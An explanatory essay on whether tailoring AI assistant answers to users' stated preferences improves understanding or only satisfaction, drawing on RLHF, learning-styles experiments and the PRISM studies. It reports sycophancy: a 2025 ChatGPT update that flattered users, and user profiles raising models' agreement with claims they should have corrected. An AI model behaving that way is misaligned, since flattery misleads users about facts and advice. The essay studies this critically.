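# Does tailoring AI responses to stated preferences improve outcomes or only satisfaction?

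## What is tailoring, and what would count as a benefit?

Tailoring means changing a response to fit something known about the person receiving it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now do it routinely. Suppose a man shopping for his first mortgage types "be brief and use diagrams" into ChatGPT's settings. ChatGPT then answers each of his questions about fixed and variable rates with four lines and a chart instead of six paragraphs. He likes the new answers better and presses the thumbs-up button.

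His thumbs-up doesn't show whether he understands mortgages any better. The short version may have removed clutter that hid the point. Or it may have left out what happens to his payments when the fixed period ends, and he would have no way of noticing. The companies that build assistants invite such instructions and also learn from such ratings, so it matters which of these usually happens.

### How assistants tailor their answers

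The simplest way to tailor responses is with a written instruction. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, custom instructions apply immediately to every chat. They can be up to 1,500 characters long on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that users state their role, a tone such as concise or formal, and a format such as bullets or tables. Users can also adjust warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji through menus. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* promises "the same capabilities" with a different "vibe", and it treats brevity as part of the vibe. That description fits emoji, but it is less obvious that it fits brevity, because a shorter answer usually contains less information.

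Users can personalize Anthropic's Claude with account-wide instructions, instructions for a single project, and "styles". *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, from Anthropic, gives the example of a concise style for quick answers and an explanatory one for learning, which fits the style to the task more than to the person.

Memory also tailors responses, but without a form to fill in. Since April 2024, ChatGPT has stored details that users ask it to keep. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that compiles notes from past chats, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a much stronger version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Gemini can draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, and according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, it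 determines for itself which of these might help with a given answer.

Instructions and memories mostly work the same way. A language model, the program behind an assistant, continues the text it receives, and the provider puts the user's details in that text before the question. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this in *PRISM-X* as the typical method in deployed systems. They built two versions of it for an experiment with 530 people. One gave the model demographic details such as age, gender and employment status. The other added a short profile that a second model had written from the person's stated wishes, past conversations and ratings.

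These methods all leave the model itself unchanged. Researchers have also proposed training a model on each person's own ratings, and Kirk and colleagues tested that too. Their model learned ten "soft tokens" for each participant, which are lists of numbers placed before the question, where words would otherwise go. Training adjusts these numbers until the model is more likely to give the kind of answer the person has chosen before. Participants rated this model only slightly higher than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

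### How ratings enter training

Ratings also shape what people get if they never touch a setting. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the picks, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard version as

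P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two responses, r is the reward, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference counts, so nobody has to give consistent absolute marks. Developers then adjust the assistant to earn more reward without straying too far from where it started. In the ideal case the result is

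new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(x, y))

where β sets how hard the training pushes. With β at 1, a response whose reward is one point higher than a rival's becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to that rival, as it was before. Neither formula has a term for what the reader learned. The reward is an estimate of what raters pick, and whatever tends to go along with a high reward becomes more common, whether or not it does the reader any good.

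Raters can pick an answer because it is correct, and reward signals can measure more than approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like the answers as one factor in its reward signals, alongside correctness, helpfulness and safety. But in an April 2025 update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It later concluded that this had probably helped make the model sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree and flatter at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It began withdrawing the update within three days.

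*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded the responses in three large collections of human comparisons by how far each one agreed with the user. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, but the margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The margin was often largest where the user was right, so these results don't show that raters simply want flattery. However, on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, the margin reached 23.4 points for moral and interpersonal claims that the graders' scheme marked as invalid. The reward therefore somewhat favours agreement, and how much depends on who is rating and what they are rating.

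### Four things a response can fit

"Personalisation" is a loose word, and at least four different things go under it.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want from responses, such as "Be brief and use diagrams", in a survey, a setting or an instruction. Much of the research uses PRISM, a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described the behaviour they wanted from AI and then rated real responses. Their descriptions were short, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) interprets them as "top of mind" preferences, which recent news or experience may influence, rather than deeply considered ones.

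An *inferred taste* is a guess based on what somebody has said or done in passing. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Ratings can also inform such guesses. A *revealed preference* is what a person's ratings of actual responses, or choices among them, show they favour, and it may differ from their stated preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that companies and researchers collect the two differently: settings pages invite people to name broad attributes, such as accurate or concise, while training relies on ratings of particular responses.

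*Personal facts* are different again. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT lists types of equipment and leaves the photographer to check compatibility, whereas with memory it names a trigger for that camera, housing and flash. The photographer's tastes hardly matter here, because the trigger either works with the camera or doesn't.

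Finally, a response can fit a person's *existing knowledge or need*. Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* includes a sample instruction that a class is at high-school level. This is a factual claim that a test of the class could show to be false, though it looks like a preference because somebody typed it into a settings box.

Companies group instructions together with facts about the user. OpenAI's examples of "preferences" include an instruction not to bring up Stan again, the fact that a user is vegetarian, and the fact that a user lives near San Francisco. Researchers also combine them. The written profiles in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues mixed demographics, stated wishes and rated conversations, so a result for those profiles can't be attributed to any one of these. A profile may also have effects its designers didn't intend. Bhattacharjee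 and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased, by about 7 percentage points, how often the models agreed with claims they should have corrected or qualified.

Teachers will recognise this confusion from the theory of learning styles, which treated a pupil's liking for pictures or speech as a guide to how to teach that pupil. The theory already appears in advice about AI, such as Coursera's *What Is a ChatGPT Personality?*, which recommends choosing a personality that can adapt to students' learning styles. An experiment that fitted explanations to what students already knew is not evidence about students who asked for diagrams. The following sections therefore label each study by what it fitted its responses to, whatever term the study itself uses.

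### Satisfaction and outcomes

*Satisfaction* is a person's own approval of a response, expressed as a rating, a ranking, a statement that they liked it, or a willingness to use it again. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants rated each conversation on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", ranked the four models they had talked to, and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's subscription, up to $10. The highest-rated model was also the one participants would pay most for 72.3% of the time, compared with 25% if the two measures were unrelated, so these measures of satisfaction overlap considerably but are not interchangeable.

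An *outcome* is a result that researchers measure apart from approval of the response. Three kinds matter here.

- **Comprehension.** The mortgage shopper could take a short test a week later, with the chat closed. "That was really clear" is not a measure of comprehension. It is a compliment, and it belongs under satisfaction.
- **Decisions.** Researchers could show people several loan offers, having worked out in advance which one costs least for a borrower in a given position, and count how many choose it.
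- **Wellbeing.** People could fill in a standard questionnaire before they start using an assistant and again some months later. The WHO-5, for example, has five items about mood, energy and interest in daily life over the past two weeks.

The WHO-5 well-being questionnaire is as subjective as a star rating, but it counts as an outcome because its questions are about the person's life, not the assistant's answer.

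Some common evaluations measure compliance with preferences rather than satisfaction or outcomes. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory by whether the model recalls facts about the user, follows known preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. The score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to company figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Compliance is most of the benefit for a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas, but for the mortgage shopper it means only that the answers got shorter, as he asked.

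### Is satisfaction a benefit in itself?

Satisfaction is sometimes the whole benefit, as when a parent asks for a bedtime story about a badger and both parent and child enjoy it. Matters of taste are similar, but early satisfaction may only predict the satisfaction that counts. For example, Google advertises book recommendations that draw on a user's reading history. The benefit depends on whether the user likes the books after finishing them, not on whether they approve of the list.

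People also accept worse performance in exchange for enjoyment, which is not obviously irrational. In 1973 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether we should give up some efficiency to make work a rewarding part of life. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people a version of this question. Each participant played a manager who had to give a project to an AI system or a human worker, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the job. Among the first 200, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy, so a worker who was ten points less accurate than the AI needed about 35 points of enjoyment to be chosen. The other 600 were also told how much was at stake. For them, offsetting one point of accuracy took 2.96 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.03 at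 medium and 6.11 at high.

These managers were deciding about other people's enjoyment in imaginary companies, and enjoying a job is not the same as approving of an answer. The specific amounts of enjoyment they would trade for better results will not carry over to AI assistants. The general pattern might, with enjoyment counting for something but counting less when the result matters more.

The stakes are higher with a mortgage. The shopper wanted to understand a loan, and perhaps to choose one, so by his own standard the answers succeed if he does. His approval is at best evidence of that. OpenAI took much the same view after its sycophantic update caused problems. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it wants users to leave having done what they came for, and it promises to get better at measuring lasting practical use rather than whether somebody "liked the answer in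 the moment". It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. That inference is weaker, because returning is another form of approval and people return to many things that do little for them.

Enjoyment may well help people learn, since a learner who likes the explanations may ask for more of them. Any such gain should show up in test results, so counting enjoyment as a separate benefit would count it twice. Benefits are harder to judge when the user's purpose is unclear. Someone who writes to an assistant about a quarrel with a sister may want comfort, advice or both, and a high rating won't show which they got.

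Another reason to tailor doesn't depend on whether it improves outcomes. An adult who asks for short answers has made a reasonable request about how to be spoken to. Overruling that request because long answers teach better on average treats the person as a student, which they didn't ask to be. Even a "top of mind" remark in a settings box deserves this weight, because such remarks are fairly durable. When Kirk and colleagues showed people their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from two years earlier, 92% agreed that the words still reflected their preferences.

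Tailoring shows this kind of respect when it follows what people ask for, and shows less of it the more the assistant guesses. Participants in the same study seem to have agreed. On a 100-point acceptability scale combining usefulness, comfort and sense of autonomy, they gave 74.2 to methods that rely on their explicit statements and ratings, and 52.5 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Attitudes cannot settle a moral question, but these ratings suggest that people distinguish between an assistant following their instructions and one guessing what they want.

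Respecting the mortgage shopper's wishes also means considering all of them. In the settings he asked for short answers, and in the chat he asked to understand mortgages. If short answers keep him from understanding mortgages, an assistant that follows only the settings isn't respecting his wishes. It could keep to the four lines and add a fifth, saying that his payments may change when the fixed period ends and that there is more to read about this if he wants.

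## What did controlled tests of learning styles find?

The mortgage shopper asked for diagrams as well as brevity. Many teachers would take this as a sign that he is a "visual learner", who will understand more from a chart than from a paragraph. Psychologists had been testing that idea on students for decades before people could ask chatbots for diagrams. Most of the better tests contradicted it. Some results seemed to support it, for reasons that apply to any attempt to give people the style they like.

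### The claim that teachers learn

A learning style is a way of taking in information that a person favours. The American Federation of Teachers' *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* points out that style is different from ability, and that calling an ability, such as a good memory for images, a style adds nothing. A 2004 review described 71 schemes for classifying styles, the most familiar of which sorts people into visual, auditory and kinesthetic (hands-on) learners. The sorting usually relies on questionnaires about what people enjoy or think works for them, so a learning style in this research is mostly a stated preference.

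Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, separated two ideas that people often treat as one. The first is that learners have preferences, which nobody disputes. These preferences are fairly stable, in that a person's score on one day predicts their score on another. The second is that people learn more when the teaching fits their preference, which Pashler and colleagues call the meshing hypothesis and others call the matching hypothesis or the matching claim.

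Many teachers believe the matching claim. Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal (2020), in *Providing Instruction Based on Students' Learning Style Preferences Does Not Improve Learning*, cite a 2012 survey of 242 teachers interested in neuroscience, in which 93% of the British and 96% of the Dutch agreed with it. Some teachers encounter the claim in their training. Tec de Monterrey's *The Persistent Myth of the Learning Styles in Education* quotes an American textbook that tells trainees certification exams may ask them to plan a lesson for diverse learning styles.

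Companies sell learning-style tests. In 2008 one vendor charged about $5 a student, and $1,225 to certify a teacher in its approach. The same family of tests includes a questionnaire for 10- to 13-year-olds that produces a report with advice for each child. Children classified as auditory learners are advised to tell a teacher who assigns reading first that they need to hear new and difficult information before they read about it.

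### What a fair test looks like

Suppose a school gives every pupil their preferred style and test scores rise. The new materials may simply be better than the old ones, in which case the school could have skipped the questionnaire. To rule this out, Pashler and colleagues set four requirements:

1. Researchers divide the learners into at least two groups by style.
2. They randomly assign the members of each group to one of at least two teaching methods.
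3. Everybody takes the same test.
4. The method that gives one group its best average score is different from the method that gives the other group its best average score.

The fourth requirement describes a crossover interaction. The matching claim predicts a particular kind, in which each group does best with its own style.

Some invented scores show why the fourth requirement matters. Half of a class prefers pictures and half prefers words, and the average test scores are these:

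| | Taught with pictures | Taught with words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer pictures | 80 | 60 |
| Prefer words | 75 | 70 |

Learners who get their preferred style average 75, the midpoint of 80 and 70, while those who get the other style average 67.5. A study that compared only these two averages would report that matching raises scores by 7.5 points. But if the teacher gave everybody pictures, the class would average 77.5, because even the learners who prefer words learn more from pictures.

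The figure that matters to the teacher is therefore

value of matching = average outcome when everyone gets their preferred style − average outcome under the best single style

which here is 75 − 77.5 = −2.5. With two groups and two styles there is a shortcut that gives the same answer:

value of matching = the smaller of p₁d₁ and p₂d₂

where p is a group's share of the class and d is the number of points its members gain from their own style over the other one. For the learners who prefer pictures, this is 0.5 × 20 = 10. For those who prefer words, it is 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5. The 10 drops out because those learners would get pictures under either policy. Matching changes only what the others receive, and it costs them five points each.

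Comparing matched with mismatched learners instead averages the two gains, 20 and −5, if the groups are equal in size, so a large gain in one group hides a loss in the other. The value of matching is positive only when both gains are positive (a crossover). If the learners who prefer words had scored 70 with pictures and 75 with words, the value would have been +2.5.

The original scores can even look like a crossover on a graph. If the horizontal axis shows the teaching method and each group has its own line, the lines cross because one group outscores the other with pictures but scores lower than the other with words. This shows which group does better under each method, but a teacher needs to know which method is better for each group. If the horizontal axis shows preference instead and each method has its own line, the line for pictures stays above the line for words because both groups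 score higher with pictures.

Even a real crossover has to be large enough to justify the cost of testing pupils, training teachers and preparing several versions of each lesson. This objection is weaker for an AI assistant, which can write a second version of an explanation with little extra work. Whether matching helps or harms learning still matters just as much, because matching could give people the worse explanation.

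### What the experiments found

By 2008, several thousand articles had touched on learning styles, but Pashler and colleagues found only one education study that arguably met their standard. In 1999, Sternberg and colleagues had tested 324 gifted high-school students and selected 112 who were much stronger in one kind of thinking (analytical, creative or practical) than in the other two. On a summer psychology course, students whose classes emphasised their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment. But the researchers removed outlying scores without saying why and did not publish the plain averages for each condition, so readers can't tell whether one kind of class would have been best for everybody. The study also matched teaching to measured ability, so it is weak evidence about preferences even if the result is sound.

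Other experiments with suitable designs found no support for matching. Massa and Mayer gave students a computer lesson on electronics, with help screens that contained either extra text or diagrams. None of nearly 20 measures of the students' preferences and abilities produced the interaction that the matching claim requires. Preferences did predict which kind of help students chose, but they were barely related to students' abilities, which may be why following them made so little difference. Cook and colleagues tested a different idea with 123 doctors in training, that some people learn better when they see a clinical problem first and others when they get the information first. The results showed no sign of this.

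Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, in *Matching Learning Style to Instructional Method*, followed the four requirements closely in a 2015 experiment with college-educated adults aged 25 to 40. An online questionnaire measured the preferences of 121 people for listening and for reading. The researchers randomly assigned 61 of them to hear or read the same two parts of *Unbroken*, a non-fiction book about the Second World War. The recording lasted a little over 16 minutes, and readers went at their own pace. Everyone then answered 48 written multiple-choice questions, and answered them again two weeks later. The test of matching used the 41 people with a clear preference. These are their average scores:

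| Preference | When tested | Audiobook | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Immediately | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| Reading | Immediately | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| Listening | Two weeks later | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| Reading | Two weeks later | 32.7 | 31.8 |

In every row, people scored slightly higher with the format they did not prefer. With the two groups weighted equally, scores with the preferred format were lower by about 0.8 questions immediately and 0.7 after two weeks. This doesn't show that mismatching helps, since each average comes from only 10 or 11 people and the differences are well within chance. A study this small could also have missed a benefit of a question or two. But the results don't support a large benefit, which is what companies that sell learning-style tests advertise.

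In this experiment, preference was related to how well people scored, but not to which format worked better for them. People who preferred reading scored higher than people who preferred listening, whichever format they got. On a separate listening comprehension test, people with a stronger preference for listening tended to do worse.

The same researchers then ran a test at a rural Pennsylvania middle school, because learning styles are mainly a theory about children. Over two days, 125 fifth graders, aged 10 and 11, listened to one set of short passages and read another, in varying order, and answered written questions after each passage. On the third day they filled in the children's questionnaire described above. Of the 107 with complete results, 73 had no clear preference between seeing and hearing, so there was no preference to match. Of the other 34, the 22 visual learners averaged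 about 39 points and the 12 auditory learners about 29.

Both groups scored one or two points higher when they listened, and the researchers found no interaction. As in the invented classroom, what suited one group also suited the other, though here the differences were small enough to be chance. The written questions may have favoured the visual learners. That could help explain why they scored higher overall, but it is harder to see why it would make them do better after listening.

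Rogowsky and colleagues suspect that by this age a preference for listening may reflect trouble with reading. If so, a child who avoids reading because of their questionnaire results will get less of the practice they most need. The experiment could not test this because it did not follow the children over time. The possibility is still a reason to be careful with preferences in general, since people may dislike a format because they have not yet learned to use it.

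Husmann and O'Loughlin looked at how students studied outside class, where they could apply matching themselves instead of having a teacher impose it. According to Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"*, the results add to the evidence that preferences don't influence performance, even when students learn on their own.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 21 studies covering 1,712 people and found that learners taught in their preferred style did better, on average, than those who weren't (g = 0.31). This means the difference between the two groups' average scores was about a third of the typical spread of individual scores.

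However, the average compares matched with mismatched learners, so it has the same weakness as the 7.5 points in the invented classroom. In Rassaei (2018), one of the pooled studies, 62 people learning English read passages in which they could call up definitions of new words, either as audio or as text. On the vocabulary tests, those who preferred listening did better with audio by roughly two units of g, but those who preferred text also did better with audio, by more than one unit. The average effect of matching is still above zero, so the study counts in favour of matching, even though its students would have learned most if all of them had got audio.

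The meta-analysis also found that at least two styles benefited from matching on 11 of 42 measures, or 26%, counting any advantage above zero as a benefit. Chance alone would produce about the same percentage. If matching had no effect, each of two styles would still show an advantage about half the time, and both would do so about a quarter of the time. Some of these benefits may still be real, but the seven studies that found them had little in common. One tested trainee pilots and another tested fifth graders, and no shared feature explained when matching might work.

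Only five of the 21 studies met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that grades education research. The others often failed because they did not report how reliable their tests were. Weak methods may have inflated the average, but this has not been shown. The five better studies did not give significantly different results from the rest, but with so few of them a difference would have been hard to detect.

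Expectations may account for some of the benefit too. Most of the studies asked people about their preferences shortly before the lesson, so a learner who had just described herself as visual might have tried harder with pictures. Moser and Zumbach tested a similar idea in 2015 by telling students, falsely, that a questionnaire had shown them to be visualisers or verbalisers. The students scored higher with materials that matched the invented label, but got no benefit from materials that matched their real questionnaire results.

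In 2025, the education researchers John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary published a much larger review, covering 17 earlier meta-analyses and, according to McGill's *Learning Styles* (2025), 105,024 people. Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) gives their main results. The average effect in studies that tested matching was d = 0.04, which is close to zero (d is on a scale nearly identical to g). In studies that correlated people's style scores with their achievement, the average correlation was r = .24, equivalent to a d of about 0.5. A reader who saw only the second figure would conclude that learning styles matter a good deal.

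The second figure doesn't measure the effect of matching, because nobody in a correlational study needs to receive a matched lesson. It also mixes up styles with strategies, the things people do to learn. For example, a questionnaire might count "I draw diagrams to organise what I have read" towards a visual style. Students who agree with this may get better marks because drawing diagrams is a good way to study. Visual style would then correlate positively with achievement, but this would be a reason to teach everybody to draw diagrams. Hattie told EducationHQ, an education news site, that research on styles has moved away from testing the matching claim and towards correlations of this kind.

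This confusion explains the gap between Hattie and O'Leary's own two figures, but not why their figure for matching is 0.04 when the 2024 figure is 0.31. One possible reason is that the 2024 team pooled individual experiments on the senses people prefer to learn through, while Hattie and O'Leary combined reviews with many different methods. The figures may also be closer than they look, because the 2024 margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.57. The individual studies in the 2024 analysis also disagreed so widely that the average describes few of them.

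It matters little which is right, because even 0.31 is no bigger than the average gain from some changes that help learners in general. Breaking a lesson into sections that learners go through at their own pace produces an average gain of about 0.32, and cutting interesting but irrelevant material produces about 0.33. Both changes need only one version of the lesson. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Learning styles*, a guide for British schools last updated in October 2025, gives no estimate of the benefit of matching because no study met its criteria for inclusion.

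### What defenders say

The essay *Science / Fiction* objects to the critics' tone, arguing that words such as "myth" and "urban legend" shame teachers and shut down debate. It has a point, because the critics' most careful statement is milder. Pashler and colleagues wrote that it would be an error to treat every version of learning styles as refuted, since many had never been properly tested. Later experiments have mainly compared pictures, text and sound, so most of the 71 schemes remain untested. But a school still has no evidence to justify spending money on an untested scheme.

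Classroom experience probably persuades more people than any review. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, praised Hattie and O'Leary's analysis for separating teaching strategies from learning strategies (Downes, 2025). But he also describes helping a man who said he preferred to work hands-on. The man suddenly understood when Downes had him share his screen and gave him pointers as he did the task. Downes offers this experience as a possible reason why 89.1% of 15,045 educators believe in matching teaching to learning styles, and asks how to reconcile it with the sceptics' results.

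The man's preference may have had little to do with his sudden understanding. He was learning a computer task, and practice with immediate feedback is a good way for almost anybody to do that. To find out whether his style mattered, Downes would have needed to teach the same task the same way to people who preferred to read instructions. If they had suddenly understood too, hands-on practice would be the best single style for the task.

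Pashler and colleagues agree that one student can grasp a point from an explanation that was useless to another, and that good teachers notice this and try something else. But they doubt that a questionnaire can tell the teacher in advance which explanation to use. A teacher who changes course after seeing a student struggle is responding to what that student has failed to understand, not to a learning-style label, so the success of the second explanation is not evidence for learning styles.

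### Feeling that one has learned

Many people feel sure that matching lessons to their learning style works for them, even though it seems to do little. Abby Knoll and colleagues suspected in *Learning style, judgements of learning, and learning of verbal and visual information* (2017) that this may be because a preferred style changes how much people think they are learning.

Jarrett (2016), in *It feels as though we learn better via our preferred learning style*, describes a study of 52 female students, all of whom believed in learning styles. Each student filled in a questionnaire about how much she liked words and pictures, then studied 30 pairs of words and 30 pairs of pictures, one pair at a time. For some pairs, she saw one item and rated how likely she was to remember the other, either immediately or after at least ten more items. In a later test, she saw one item from each pair and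 had to recall the other.

Students with a stronger preference for words were more confident that they would remember word pairs they had just seen, and those with a stronger preference for pictures were more confident about picture pairs. Neither preference was related to what they later recalled. Pictures were easier to remember whatever students preferred, so those who preferred words were most confident about the material that was harder to remember.

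The experiment was small, and memorising pairs of objects is very different from understanding a mortgage. It also didn't measure what people do with their extra confidence. Sumeracki suggests in *How do Learning Styles Affect Learning Predictions?* that they may stop studying too early, which is plausible but would need its own test. The result still casts doubt on much of the research that favours learning styles because, according to the University of Michigan's *Roundup on Research*, many of those studies measure success by students' satisfaction or their own account of how well they did.

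The extra confidence also faded quickly. Students' preferences no longer predicted their ratings when they gave them after a delay or judged a whole list. Jarrett suggests that by then they were probably trying to recall the missing item, and found out whether they could. People usually rate an AI assistant's answer while it is still on screen, before they have had to remember any of it.

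## Do stated preferences predict what people like in AI responses?

The learning-styles experiments mostly assumed that people who say they prefer pictures will like the version with pictures. That assumption is less safe with an AI assistant, because people often fill in a settings box before they have seen the answers it will produce. The mortgage shopper asked for brevity, but he might pick a long answer if he saw it next to a short one. If stated preferences don't predict approval, tailoring answers to them may not even satisfy people, let alone teach them anything. The studies that test this measure only satisfaction, and most of them collected stated and revealed preferences from the same people.

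### What people say they want

Much of the evidence comes from the PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants wrote a description of how an AI should behave, then used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on.

After the survey, participants talked to real models. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer with a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated how well its first answer did on the qualities from the survey and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial, so PRISM's conversations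 are more often about matters of opinion than typical ChatGPT conversations are.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 49% of people asked for truthfulness in their written descriptions, making it the most common wish. Most other wishes each came from fewer than a quarter of people. But people meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. The instruction "be truthful" in a settings box doesn't specify which of these the user means.

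Some of the sliders also give an assistant little to tailor to, because nearly everybody wants the same thing. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 90 out of 100, with little disagreement, which is a good reason to improve them for everybody. People disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, and that slider averaged 54.

### What people rate highly

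Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test whether these priorities predict ratings. They analysed seven of the slider questions and 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. They compared only answers to the same message, so a harsh rater or a dull topic could not distort the results.

They measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were rough stand-ins for the qualities in the survey. For example, the number of figures and capitalised words per hundred words stood in for "factual and informative". The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length, lists and headings, and refusals.

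Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer that was one standard deviation longer, roughly the typical difference between answers to the same message, scored 5.56 points higher when the other features were equal. Relevance to the message was associated with an increase of 3.69 points, and lists and headings with an increase of 1.93. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" were associated with a decrease of 2.14 points. Phrases urging caution made almost no difference, although participants had given safety an average importance of 80.

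Participants may have liked longer answers for their content rather than their length, since longer answers usually contain more and participants tended to judge them more factual and informative. None of the answers were very long, because the PRISM researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words, and the median was 57. "Longer" here means a full paragraph instead of a couple of sentences, so the result doesn't show that the mortgage shopper would prefer six paragraphs to four lines.

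The main test was whether people who care more about a quality respond more strongly to it. Chen and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary from person to person:

rating points per unit of the feature = β + γ × S

where S is how important the person said the matching quality was, relative to their other priorities, β is the effect of the feature for somebody who gives that quality average priority, and γ is how much the effect grows as the priority rises. If stated priorities guide ratings, γ should be positive. Averaged over the seven qualities, it was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who put factuality first didn't respond more strongly to answers full of figures and names.

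Counting figures and capital letters is a poor way to measure factuality, and the count was barely related to how factual participants thought an answer was, so results based on it are weak evidence that people don't know what they want. Chen and colleagues therefore also used other participants' judgments of the model that wrote each answer. With both measures in one analysis, the average γ was 0.00 for the text features and 0.85 for other people's judgments. When they deliberately matched each priority with judgments about a different quality, the average fell to −0.06.

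Stated priorities are therefore related to which models people prefer. For example, people who say they value a range of viewpoints tend to favour models that other people find good at presenting them. But these priorities are hard to apply, because an assistant has to decide how long an answer should be, whether to use a list and which facts to include, and "I value factual answers" gives little guidance on any of these.

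### Asking for something specific

Requests about length were more useful. After each conversation, participants could write what they would change. Chen and colleagues searched these comments and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer or more detailed ones.

People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations favoured longer answers less in the conversation being studied. Taken literally, the estimate implies that the usual 5.56-point advantage of longer answers would fall by 6.16 points for someone who asked for shorter answers every time, so that person would no longer favour longer answers. Few people, if any, came close to asking that consistently. The pattern was weaker but still held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. It also held after they accounted for relative priorities on the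 sliders, and those priorities added no detectable information about length.

The search missed most indirect requests. An independent reader's check of a sample of the comments suggested that the search had caught only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers. The percentages are therefore too low, and the errors could have made the estimated effect too large or too small.

This is encouraging for the mortgage shopper, whose "be brief" is a specific request. But PRISM participants asked for shorter answers after reading some that they found too long, whereas people may write a settings instruction before they have read any. A complaint about real answers is partly a revealed preference, so these results are better evidence for asking people what they would change about answers they have read than for asking new users to describe their taste.

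Even useful information about a person may not improve an assistant's guesses by much. Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A model that knew nothing about the individual was right 65.8% of the time. These are some of the changes when they added information or improved the model:

| Change to the prediction | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
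|---|---|
| Add slider priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Add slider priorities, matched with other people's judgments | +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add requests and comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a better general model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

The gain of 0.13 percentage points was the largest from any personal information, and it means about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. The better general model made about one more correct prediction in every 90 pairs. A company with PRISM's data and a limited budget would have done better to study what people in general like than to add personal information.

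### The same people two years later

Prediction tests tailoring only indirectly, because nobody in that analysis received a tailored answer. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back for the PRISM-X experiment, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic version of Llama, Meta's freely available model. The second was trained further on the pooled ratings of PRISM participants. The third had the same kind of training plus the ten soft tokens learned from that person's own ratings. The fourth was a Llama model with a written description of the person in its instructions.

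Participants had four sets of conversations. They could talk about anything in one, and the others were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they sent one message to all four models and picked the best answer. They then chatted with all four side by side for at least two minutes before rating them. These are the results:

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating (0–100), compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
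|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training plus personal tokens | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's ratings produced answers that people liked more, even two years later and on emotional wellbeing, a subject the PRISM conversations had not specifically covered. But about three-quarters of the gain came without any knowledge of who the person was. The personal tokens added 1.46 points out of 100. When participants ranked the four models after talking to them, the rankings did not clearly distinguish the two trained models.

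Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share enough preferences for a pooled model to suit most of them. The pooled model may also tailor its answers without knowing who is asking. People who want different things often ask about different things, so the model can learn to answer each kind of question the way the people who ask it like.

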